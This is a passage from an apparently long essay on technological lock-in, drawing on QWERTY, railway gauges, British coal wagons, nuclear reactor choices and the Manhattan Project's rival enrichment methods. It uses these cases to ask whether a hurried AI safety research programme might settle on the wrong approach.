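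The critics also draw on evidence from the 1880s, when rival layouts were still competing. Popular histories credit QWERTY's victory to a single contest in Cincinnati in 1888, which Frank McGurrin won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found reports of many other contests, including one in which Thomas Osborne reached 142 words a minute over five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. Other layouts clearly had a chance to prove themselves. Puffert points out that this doesn't answer David, who argued that QWERTY won because independent teachers taught touch typing on it first. Manufacturers could have trained typists on their own layouts, but Liebowitz and Margolis offer no evidence that they did so in the years that mattered.

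### What QWERTY was for

Neil Kay instead asked how well QWERTY did its original job of preventing jams. Sholes's machine held 44 type bars in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession. There were 26 letters and only 18 numbers and punctuation marks to put between them, so some letters had to be neighbours. The best arrangement would therefore put letters side by side only if they rarely occur together in English, such as F and V.

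Kay counted how often neighbouring letters followed each other in the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports the Dvorak figure from a version of the test that Kay published in 2013. The alphabetical figure comes from the 2011 paper.

| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the book | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 1,000 words |
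| Dvorak | 2,358 | 61 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 26 words |

QWERTY was far better than Dvorak would have been on the machine it was designed for. Galbraith and Kay conclude that it was clever engineering that its inventors kept as a trade secret, and that economists should stop using it as their standard example of an inferior technology. The evidence for the inventors' intentions is indirect, since Galbraith and Kay found only minor references to the layout in some 600 letters and other documents, but the counts are hard to explain as luck.

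They do much less to show that QWERTY remained a good choice. By the early 1900s the dominant design was a typewriter that printed where the typist could see, and a solution to jams in a hidden ring of type bars was of little use on it. In 2011 Kay had read the same kind of result as strong support for David and Arthur, because a layout designed for a temporary problem had outlived it. That reading seems right, and the same could happen with any early choice. A method can be the best available for the systems that exist when people adopt it and still be the wrong one for later systems.

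### Tests in the laboratory

Historical cases can't be rerun, so economists have also tried to produce lock-in in experiments with volunteers. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between two platforms. Each platform paid more when others joined it too, and one was better for everybody if they all chose it. Groups almost always ended up on the better platform.

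Other experimenters later repeated the game and got the same result. They then raised some of the payments players received while the group was divided, without changing which platform was anyone's best reply to the others' choices. After this seemingly trivial change, groups often failed to agree on the better platform. Players seemed to be learning from what had recently paid well instead of reasoning about where the group should end up. Groups also did worse when the inferior platform had the market to itself at the start, which earlier experiments had not found. So people can escape a bad standard in the laboratory, but a head start for the inferior platform can make this harder, and success depends on details that a designer might think harmless.

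These games involve small groups, and a player who changes platform gives up very little, whereas a typist who switches gives up a hundred hours of practice and an engineer may give up a career's worth of knowledge. Small groups can also settle on a common choice by trial and error, which is much harder for thousands of strangers who decide years apart. Most importantly, the experimenters design one platform to be better and pay players accordingly. The games can therefore test whether people coordinate on a good option once its rewards are visible, but not what happens when nobody knows which option is good.

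### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railways are a much larger test case. More than half of the world's routes use the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that Stephenson brought from the coal tramways, although engineers have usually preferred a broader one. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many others, had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks the later history of gauges might have been very different if they had won. Many railway engineers would still choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the gain would justify converting existing lines.

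The larger cost came from having too many gauges. Builders who expected to serve only local traffic saw no reason to match distant lines, and by the 1870s six gauges were common in North America. Trains could not simply run through where two gauges met. The North American companies converted fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, and Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Other countries waited until conversion had become very expensive. Spain has kept a different gauge from France because changing it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes the remaining breaks of gauge in India and Australia as expensive burdens on commerce.

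Puffert attributes most of this to poor foresight rather than market failure, which makes it second-degree path dependence. The losses were still real, and some have lasted more than a century.

Britain's use of small coal wagons comes closer to an avoidable error. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons that mostly belonged to the collieries. The historian Peter Scott calculated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries.

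No railway could save much until most of the old wagons had gone, but regulations written to protect wagon owners required railways to carry even decrepit wagons at fixed rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. These rules had made sense in the nineteenth century, and they kept the wagons running long afterwards. Whether this was a third-degree error depends on what it would have cost to change the rules sooner, which Scott did not estimate. It is still the strongest of these cases, and government regulation was part of the cause.

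### How lock-in ends

The wagons disappeared after the Second World War, when the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. A single owner then paid to replace the wagons and received all the savings, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to switch first. A buyer large enough to make everyone switch can have the same effect. If Strong's results had favoured the Dvorak keyboard, the American government might have done this in 1956.

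A converter lets people use one standard without giving up their connection to the other. On railways, a third rail lets trains of two gauges share a line, and some trains have wheels that adjust at the border. Computers do the same for typists, because anyone can switch the layout in software. Still, few people have switched to Dvorak, either because the benefit is small or because a converter doesn't spare them the retraining. Converters also don't guarantee better prices. Kopczewski, Krawczyk and Kusztelak (2013) ran a virtual market where students played both buyers and sellers, described in *Enforced compatibility and control of switching costs in markets with network externalities*. Compulsory compatibility and lower switching costs helped buyers move to whichever product was currently cheaper, but sellers didn't change how they set prices.

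A neglected technology can spread through new uses without first displacing the leader. From the 1860s, railway builders in mountainous country chose narrow gauges because the trains could take sharper curves, which saved on bridges and tunnels. The established gauge had less of an advantage where there were no lines to connect to.

Lock-in sometimes ends because the leading option stops working. Farmers can control pests with chemicals or rely partly on insects that eat the pests, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field kills those insects too. Each farmer therefore has a reason to do what the neighbours do, and whole districts settle on one system. Puffert describes how this pattern has sometimes broken when a new pest arrived or pests evolved resistance to a pesticide. This depends on the failure being visible, as it is when a crop is dying, because people have no reason to abandon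 a method if they don't notice it failing.

### When the choice is a line of research

Most of this evidence concerns products that people buy and can compare. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, but added that less is known outside markets, where governments and universities choose most of their research. Some of the critics' arguments apply poorly to research.

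Researchers know much less about the merits of their options. Strong could settle a dispute about typing speed with 20 typists and a few months of practice. Nobody can measure a research method's eventual value that way, because the research is done to find out what the method can do. Mistakes are therefore more likely to be second-degree errors, which are easier to excuse and take longer to discover.

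A neglected method also has no owner who would invest to overcome a bad start. Weyl and White argue that companies with competing platforms greatly reduce the risk of inefficient lock-in by attracting users first and earning revenue from them later. A philanthropist or a determined professor may keep a neglected approach going, but neither has an investor's reason to spend heavily on it.

Other differences make research easier to reopen. Two laboratories can use incompatible methods at far less cost than two railways whose different gauges meet at a border, so there is less pressure to settle on one standard. Researchers also publish their results, and a later group can pick up an abandoned idea from the papers without buying out its previous users. How quickly it could do so depends on how much the papers left out. If the work relied on unpublished code, special equipment or judgement gained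 through practice, the new group would have to relearn much of it and would need funding for the years before it caught up.

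## Did the rush to civilian nuclear power fix the wrong reactor?

Nuclear power resembles a crash programme for AI safety more closely than keyboards or railways do. Governments paid for much of the early research, hurried because they feared a rival, and had to choose between methods that nobody had yet run at full scale. Cowan, the economist who modelled a central authority's choices, argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that the light water reactor dominates the world market largely because the US Navy developed it for submarines, and that by the time other designs were ready it was too well established to displace.

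### Three families of reactor

Reactors produce heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Most designs have a moderator, which slows the neutrons to make them more likely to split atoms, and a coolant, which carries the heat away to make steam. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* lists the main candidates for a moderator as graphite, ordinary water and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

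| Family | Moderator | Coolant | Early fuel | Early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | Britain, France |

Light water reactors come in two versions. In one, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and in the other it boils inside the reactor.

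Ordinary water is cheap but absorbs more neutrons than heavy water. A light water reactor therefore needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the type of uranium that splits easily. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors* explains that a reactor using graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium. The United States could enrich uranium because it had built the plants for its wartime bomb programme. DeLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, describes how American secrecy laws then denied enriched fuel to Canada and Britain, and how France was also refused it. Engineers in all three countries designed reactors that didn't need it, so each country's first choice of reactor depended heavily on which fuel it had.

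According to Cowan, engineers thought in 1955 that about 100 reactor designs might work, and by 1958 they were seriously considering about 12. Nobody could have afforded to build 100 kinds of power station, so the field had to narrow somehow.

### A reactor for submarines

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, began with two designs, one cooled by pressurised water and the other by liquid sodium. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020) reports that Rickover at first preferred sodium, which allowed silent pumps and made more efficient use of the heat. But the sodium prototype leaked, and so did the submarine *Seawolf*, because Rickover had insisted on building both at the same time. The navy eventually gave *Seawolf* a pressurised water reactor.

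Water suited submarines well. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be very compact, and naval engineers already understood water systems. Rickover skipped the cheap pilot model that others recommended and went straight to a full-scale prototype, which started up in March 1953. The submarine *Nautilus* put to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover tried two approaches and dropped the one that leaked. This crash programme was an excellent way to get a submarine reactor quickly.

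A power station doesn't have to fit inside a hull, and its owners care much more than a navy does about the price of electricity. But naval work had already produced a tested pressurised-water design, experienced engineers, and suppliers who could make the pumps and valves.

Cowan links the civilian programme's haste to the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly, and the United States did not want to fall behind in peaceful uses as well. The same rivalry had already helped push one civilian project into military work. General Electric had been developing a sodium-cooled reactor that was supposed to become the world's first economical nuclear power plant. In April 1950 the project moved to the submarine programme, partly because it was proving harder than expected and partly because the military situation was getting worse.

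In 1953 President Eisenhower promised the United Nations that America would share the benefits of peaceful nuclear power. His administration had recently cancelled a troubled reactor for an aircraft carrier, and converting that project was the quickest way to produce a civilian plant. Rickover's team did so at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and finished the plant in late 1957. Touran puts its capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuel plant. Shippingport showed that a pressurised water reactor could supply a city, but it did not show that this was the best type of reactor for the job.

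On paper, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency in charge, had a diverse portfolio that extended beyond Shippingport. Its 1954 five-year plan covered five designs, including a sodium-cooled graphite reactor and one whose fuel was dissolved in liquid. The commission then invited utilities and manufacturers to build demonstration plants with government help, and these covered eight technologies. The National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC) at Idaho National Laboratory estimates that Americans had spent about $11 billion in 2017 dollars on civilian nuclear development by 1962, with the AEC paying 58%.

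### How the lead grew

Few utilities wanted a nuclear plant until General Electric offered one at a fixed price. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered the Oyster Creek plant under such a deal, called a turnkey contract because the manufacturer delivers a plant ready to run. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Utilities ordered six light water reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967, by deLeon's count.

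Both manufacturers lost heavily on the turnkey plants and stopped offering the contracts in mid-1966. Utilities still placed 44 further orders without a fixed price in the next year and a half, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history that the US Department of Energy commissioned. By the time Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969, about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants. Most of them had therefore chosen a reactor before they could see what a full-size one cost to build or run.

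General Electric and Westinghouse subsidised early buyers, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a better technology to do. But their willingness to lose money is weak evidence that light water was better, because they had the money to outlast smaller competitors and a design that was ready to sell. A company with a promising design that needed another ten years of work couldn't have made the same offer.

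The American government also supported light water reactors abroad. Cowan points to the subsidies it offered for American-type reactors through Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation. In the early 1960s two German utilities chose an American boiling water reactor over a British gas-graphite one for their plant at Gundremmingen, with enriched uranium supplied through Euratom. Other European companies saw that Germany was moving towards light water.

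Sweden had planned to run heavy-water reactors on its own uranium, which would make it self-sufficient and keep open the possibility of a Swedish bomb. Then the United States began exporting cheap enriched uranium, partly to gain more control over nuclear development elsewhere. Fjæstad (2009), in *Why Did the Breeder Reactor Fail?*, gives this as one reason Sweden switched to light water. The other was the trouble Sweden was having with heavy-water reactors. The plant at Marviken went over budget and could not meet its safety requirements, so the developers abandoned the reactor in 1970 and installed an oil furnace to make use of the electrical equipment.

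In France, the atomic energy agency wanted to keep building gas-graphite reactors, but the state electricity company had to pay for them. From 1967 the electricity company and French manufacturers campaigned publicly for a change, citing the much lower costs of American reactors. France switched to light water at the end of the decade and later built many pressurised water reactors.

Britain took longer to adopt an American design. It had opened a gas-graphite plant at Calder Hall in 1956, before Shippingport was finished, and in the mid-1960s it chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor over an American boiling water design. The gas-cooled reactor had serious problems. In 1973 the national electricity generator asked to buy American pressurised water reactors, but the government chose another British design, which also had problems. Britain eventually built a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell.

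These decisions don't fully support either side of the argument. Utilities with experience of gas-graphite reactors wanted to abandon them, which suggests that light water had real advantages. But the French campaigners were impressed by American prices from a time when manufacturers were selling at a loss and hardly any full-size plants were running.

Canada took a slower route. Its first heavy water demonstration plant, with a capacity of 22 megawatts, started up in 1962. Ontario's public utility ordered two 500-megawatt units in 1964, shortly before the rush of American orders for light water reactors. Canadian engineers had no enriched uranium that might have drawn them to another design, and the government developer, the manufacturer and the utility worked closely together. By December 1973, deLeon reports, Canada was generating 85% more nuclear power per person than the United States.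 A country could succeed with a rival design if it kept going, although by then most foreign customers had chosen other suppliers.

Heavy-water reactors also improved with use. Cowan found that start-up times at Ontario's Pickering station fell from 91 days to 12. At full power, a 500-megawatt unit would produce about 950,000 megawatt-hours in the 79 days saved. Arthur assumes this kind of learning in his model, and it happened in a design with far fewer users than light water. Other neglected designs might also have improved if anyone had built enough of them.

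Construction costs rose instead of falling. Gillespie and colleagues found that American turnkey plants had cost about $1,200 per kilowatt, after adjusting for inflation, while plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost more than $4,000. Later plants were larger and more complicated, and regulators demanded more safety equipment. Those changes may hide some savings from learning. Even so, cheaper construction can't explain why buyers stayed with light water. Its increasing returns came from operating experience, trained people, established suppliers and the confidence customers gained from seeing others buy the same thing.

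### Was light water worse?

Cowan's main evidence is the load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce by running at full power all year. Light water reactors averaged 63% and heavy water reactors 73%. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt plant would produce about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year with light water and 6.4 million with heavy water, or 16% more. Cowan also cites comparisons from Ontario in which heavy water was cheaper. He admits that none of this is conclusive.

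Some of the gap arises because operators can refuel Canadian reactors while they are running, whereas most light water reactors have to shut down. But a load factor depends on the operator as well as the design, and the figures compare different owners. Ontario had one utility with a growing fleet of similar reactors. In the United States, 61 utilities bought nuclear plants and 31 of them had only one reactor, so about half were operating a complicated new reactor without a second one to learn from. The Ontario cost comparisons have a similar weakness, because a province that had built its industry around heavy water would have found light water unusually expensive to adopt.

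The best case for the other side comes from Gillespie and colleagues, who conclude that light water produced the most economical and reliable results in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants, and that the AEC narrowed its support for that reason. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* likewise credits the early demonstrations with weeding out designs that were too difficult, less safe or uneconomic. If that is right, the AEC compared the designs fairly and chose light water on its merits.

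The list of completed demonstration plants makes the contest look less even.

| Design | Plants completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | 8 | Launched the commercial industry, although one plant never entered commercial operation |
| Sodium graphite | 1 | Equipment failures; the AEC gave up the design in 1964 |
| Organic liquid | 1 | Long delay in starting; the AEC ended support in 1963 |
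| Fast breeder | 1 | Core meltdown in 1966 |
| Heavy water | 1 | Delays and operating problems |
| Helium-cooled graphite | 1 | Completed in 1967, after the rush of light water orders had begun |

Each rival design had one plant, while light water had eight. One of the light water plants, Pathfinder, also failed, because superheating its steam proved too difficult. Nobody concluded that light water didn't work, since the other seven plants did. But when the sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, failed, that whole type of reactor was abandoned. Much of the trouble at Hallam came from significant changes its designers had made to the design of an experimental reactor that had worked. A hurried director may reasonably drop a method after one bad result, as in Cowan's bandit model, but that result is weak evidence that the method was bad.

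The rivals also started later. According to the list in *Innovation Pathway Study*, the first American experimental reactors using light water ran in 1953. The first to use heavy water as both moderator and coolant started in 1960, only three years before the Oyster Creek order. British-style reactors cooled with carbon dioxide don't appear among the completed American demonstrations.

Gillespie and colleagues note that the AEC made its selection before commercial competition began, and that the market then did little to correct or confirm the choice. Buyers placed most of their orders before they had reliable figures for construction and operation. Even competition between the two light-water designs produced no clear winner on cost.

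Later experience hasn't settled whether light water was the wrong choice. Western companies have run badly over budget on recent light water plants, but they built few plants of other kinds for comparison, and we can't know how well a neglected design would have done after the same decades of work. Heavy water was probably a serious competitor, and may have been better in some countries, but the merits of most of the other designs are unknown.

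### Rules that fit one kind of reactor

A utility that thought another design was better would still have faced a regulator whose rules had developed alongside light-water reactors. In *Pressuring light water*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg calls this a formidable barrier, especially in countries that copied the American approach of prescribing detailed requirements.

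The barrier resulted from sensible decisions. In the 1960s, safety researchers thought that the worst plausible accident in a water-cooled reactor was a broken pipe that drained the water and let the core overheat. Regulators therefore needed to know how quickly emergency water would arrive and whether the pumps would work. Engineers wrote computer models to answer those questions, laboratories tested the models, and inspectors learned what to look for. Each new plant added experience and often led to new rules.

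Liquid sodium can react explosively with air and water, so a leak in a sodium-cooled reactor is dangerous in ways that rules about water pipes don't cover. A company that wants to build one must show which existing rules make sense for its design, propose replacements for the others, and pay for tests to support those replacements. The regulator needs staff who can judge this work. Even a safer or cheaper design would have to go through the same process, and its first buyer would bear costs that later buyers could avoid.

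The need for new fuel and parts also makes it harder to switch reactor types. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *The Case for the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program* (2025) points out that the first plant of a new type needs new methods of analysis, new suppliers and new facilities for making fuel. Old research is only a partial substitute. The chemist Cheryl Rofer thinks experiments from the 1960s offer barely a proof of concept, because technology and regulations have changed too much for the data to be reliable. In a regulated field, researchers who revive an abandoned idea may have to repeat most of the work before anyone is allowed to use it.

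### Milton Shaw and the breeder

The American government narrowed its reactor research a second time, this time largely because of one official. Rofer, who worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos at the time, describes the decision and its effects in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015).

Milton Shaw had worked under Rickover and led the team at Shippingport. In 1964 he became head of reactor development at the AEC. The national laboratories were then studying many designs, including gas-cooled reactors and reactors with fuel dissolved in molten salt. From about 1968, Shaw put the division's resources into one design, a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid metal, and dropped the others.

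A breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium faster than it uses up its fuel. According to Fjæstad, a breeder can use about 80% of the energy in uranium, compared with about 2% in a light water reactor. Experts expected electricity demand to keep rising and uranium to run short. If both forecasts had been right, a fortyfold improvement in fuel use would have been worth a great deal of trouble.

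Shaw's preference for breeders was quite ordinary. In the mid-1960s, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands were each spending about half of their governments' nuclear power budgets on them. His programme was unusual in how completely he cleared away the alternatives and how little he consulted the people working on them. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was reportedly livid. The head of Argonne National Laboratory had already objected that the laboratory's purpose was "not to build submarines but to produce knowledge".

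That objection is a good description of the mistake. Rickover's methods had worked for a machine when engineers could find its main problems by building it. The breeder had many more unknowns. A small experimental breeder had partly melted down in 1955, and the AEC had signed a contract for the larger Fermi plant near Detroit although its own safety advisers wanted more research. Fermi had a meltdown in 1966. Shaw still organised the next stage as if the remaining work mostly required discipline.

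Shaw's programme never built the prototype it had planned for Clinch River, Tennessee. The work was slow and expensive, and people increasingly worried that plutonium from breeders would help other countries make bombs. Prospectors found more uranium, so saving it mattered less. The programme also lost its protectors in Congress when the committee that had supported it was abolished. Congress stopped funding Clinch River in 1983.

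The breeder was never locked in, because its failure and its costs were public and politicians could cancel it. But cancelling it didn't bring back the research that Shaw had ended to pay for it. Teams had broken up, and some of the safety researchers had taken their concerns to groups critical of nuclear power. A crash programme can do lasting damage to competing approaches even if the approach it funds is later abandoned.

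Rofer also argues that continued safety research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, both of which involved a loss of cooling. This is possible, but it is more speculative than Rofer's convincing account of what Shaw stopped, because the research would have had to produce the right improvements and the plants' owners would have had to adopt them. Rofer lost a workplace because of the decision, and acknowledges that the full explanation for it is probably in archives.

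### The alternatives in 2025 and 2026

Most of the "advanced" reactors that companies now promote are old ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2019) notes that scientists have studied most of them since the beginning of the nuclear age, but relatively few reached a commercial-scale demonstration. The American government's Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program is now helping to pay for two first-of-a-kind demonstration plants, one cooled by helium and the other by sodium. By February 2025 the expected cost of both was rising, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance warned that they would need more public and private money.

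On 9 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of X-energy's helium-cooled Xe-100 reactors for the chemical company Dow (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*). It was the first such permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, and the year's third construction permit for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026). A determined and well-funded company can evidently get past the regulatory barrier.

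Dow is also an unusual customer. The reactors will supply its plant with heat as well as electricity, according to Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*. Lindberg suggested such niche markets as a way out of lock-in, because developers can gain experience with a new design there before it has to compete with light-water reactors on the price of electricity. Mountain railways were a similar niche for narrow-gauge track.

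The sodium-cooled project, TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming, is under construction but has lost its main contractor. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in September that TerraPower would look for a replacement. TerraPower still expected to start supplying power in 2031, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026). Britain began assessing the 345-megawatt design in June, according to *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

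These projects show that people can reopen the choice after about half a century, at considerable expense, but not yet that the neglected designs are better. A working plant would provide some evidence, but it would be a first attempt competing with a design that has thousands of reactor-years of operating experience, so a high initial price would be weak evidence that the neglected design is worse.

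### How far the case supports the fear

Reactor history strongly supports the claim that a hurried government programme will favour one approach. The AEC deliberately funded several designs, yet its programme still favoured light water, which entered the civilian contest with the US Navy's backing, went through more trials than any rival, and was ready to sell when customers appeared. An AI safety programme could begin with a similar imbalance if it adopted methods that companies had developed for their products, and equal access to new grants would not remove that head start.

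The claim that the favoured approach was wrong is much weaker. Cowan's evidence suggests that heavy water was a good design, but does not show that most countries should have chosen it. Several utilities that knew the alternatives preferred light water, and the Soviet Union chose pressurised water as one of its two standard designs after developing at least six. The breeder was a clearer mistake, at least for the United States, because the expected uranium shortage did not happen. But many foreign experts made the same bad forecast as American officials, and that error was harder to avoid than Shaw's decision to stop nearly everything else.

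There is a good case that the choice of light water became hard to reverse. A rival reactor needs its own fuel supplies, test data and licensing rules before its merits can count for much, and American regulators issued no construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor for nearly 60 years. Light water's long dominance is weaker evidence, because a superior reactor would also have lasted. Lindberg adds that people who lost confidence in light water might give up on nuclear power altogether instead of trying another reactor, a possibility that Arthur's model leaves out.

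## When have urgent programmes kept rival methods alive?

The Atomic Energy Commission paid for several kinds of reactor but gave light water most of the trials. Two other American crash programmes divided their support more evenly among rival methods, even though their deadlines were tighter. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant to make material for its bombs, and Operation Warp Speed backed six Covid vaccines at once. Both programmes succeeded, and they are the best evidence that a hurried government can support rival methods. However, the Manhattan Project also left the United States with a method of enriching uranium that most of the world later gave up.

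### Five routes to a bomb

The bomb's designers had two possible explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier, so engineers had to separate the two by that small difference in weight. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes four ways of separating uranium and one of making plutonium.

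| Method | How it works | Main early difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily | Nobody could make a good enough barrier |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more | One machine of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect a gram |
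| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws the heavier atoms outwards | Vibration broke the parts, and a plant might need tens of thousands of machines |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Lighter atoms gather near the hot wall of a tall pipe and rise | Scientists understood the theory poorly |
| Plutonium production | A reactor makes plutonium, and chemists extract it | Nobody had run a reactor until December 1942 |

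Expert opinion was a poor guide to which method would work, and the favourite changed three times in about two years. Many scientists first favoured the centrifuge, which received much of the early money for separation. In July 1941 a British group called the MAUD Committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other four methods. By the autumn of 1942 the physicist Ernest Lawrence had pushed electromagnetic separation into the lead, and the project's scientific committee considered relying on it alone. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior managers, talked the committee out of it. A few weeks later a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first again.

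### The decision to fund several

In May 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, asked for recommendations on every approach to the bomb, regardless of cost. On 23 May the scientists leading the work proposed to push four methods towards full production: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, centrifuges and plutonium. Gosling says they did this because they could not identify a front-runner. They also had plenty of money and feared that Germany was ahead.

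General Leslie Groves took charge in September and promised decisions by the end of the year. When reactor designers in Chicago could not agree on a design, Groves gave them a week to choose. He told them that a wrong decision was better than no decision, and that if no design stood out they should pursue more than one, because time was worth more than money.

In November Groves and Conant recommended dropping the centrifuge, and the committee overseeing the project agreed. The other three methods went straight to full-scale plants without the usual small trial plant. Bush explained the choice to the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). He had hoped to cut the four methods to one or two within six months, but did not think it safe to keep fewer than three.

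The reviewing engineers liked Lawrence's electromagnetic method least, but they sensibly left it a limited role. They calculated that a plant would need at least 22,000 cells to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, which was impractical, but said they would change their minds if the output of each cell rose fivefold. Meanwhile they recommended a plant of 110 cells for about $10 million, because it was the quickest way to get 100 grams for experiments.

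### What the plants cost and delivered

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives spending to the end of 1945, including operation. The forecasts below come from Bush's report and cover only construction.

| Method and plant | Forecast in December 1942 | Spent by end of 1945 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion, K-25 | $150 million | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium |
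| Electromagnetic, Y-12 | $10 million | $478 million | Weapon-grade uranium |
| Thermal diffusion, S-50 | Not in the plan | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium |
| Plutonium, Hanford | $100 million | $390 million | Plutonium |

Y-12 grew far beyond the plant the engineers had recommended because Lawrence kept persuading Groves to enlarge it. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited its magnets, and in December 1943 Groves shut down the first section. K-25 was in worse trouble, since its builders still had no usable barrier. Groves had already given up on making either plant do the whole job. K-25 would skip the most troublesome final stages and send partly enriched uranium to Y-12 for further enrichment.

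Help then came from thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected. A government committee had decided against pursuing it in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it with the Navy's support. President Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves knew little about Abelson's progress until April 1944, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote to him about it. Abelson's process could not easily make weapon-grade uranium, but it could improve the material going into Y-12. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. The new plant cost about 3% as much as K-25.

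Running the plants in series made sense because an electromagnetic machine can process only a limited amount of uranium a day. Each kilogram of natural uranium contains about 7 grams of uranium-235. If another plant first raises that to 14 grams, the same machine can collect roughly twice as much uranium-235. By March 1945 the last stage of Y-12 was making weapon-grade uranium from the product of its own first stage and small amounts from the two diffusion plants.

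The adopters in Arthur's model must choose one technology or the other. The uranium plants looked like competitors in 1942 but turned out to be good at different parts of the same job. Groves could combine them only because they all still existed, one of them thanks to a different funder. A crash programme may need ideas it has turned down, so it does harm if it hires away everyone still working on them.

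In hindsight, the Manhattan Project could have succeeded with fewer plants. Plutonium supplied two of the three bombs exploded in 1945, and Hanford, which made it, cost less than 40% as much as the three uranium plants together. But in the summer of 1944, plutonium looked like the route most likely to fail.

### The plutonium gun

An atomic bomb must quickly bring together enough uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the material blows or melts itself apart with little effect. Los Alamos planned to use a gun to fire one piece of material into another. Engineers understood artillery, and the same design was expected to work for both uranium and plutonium.

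The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had identified plutonium, warned that plutonium left in a reactor could absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. Measurements confirmed that plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge contained plutonium-240. In a gun-type bomb, neutrons from the plutonium-240 would start the chain reaction too early, and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they met. Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944, when Hanford's first reactor was almost finished.

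The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it from every side until it is dense enough to explode. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea with relatively little attention from others. William Parsons, who ran the ordnance work, gave it a low priority because the gun was more familiar, and Neddermeyer had trouble getting the material to collapse evenly. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even and would need less plutonium, which could also be less pure. This excited Oppenheimer, who assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to work on it. By March 1944 the laboratory had a model of an implosion bomb to test with aircraft.

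Implosion still seemed unlikely to work when the gun design failed. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks, creating one division to study implosion and design the bomb and another to develop the explosives. Groves and Conant sent him scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The laboratory exploded the first implosion device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after it had abandoned the gun design.

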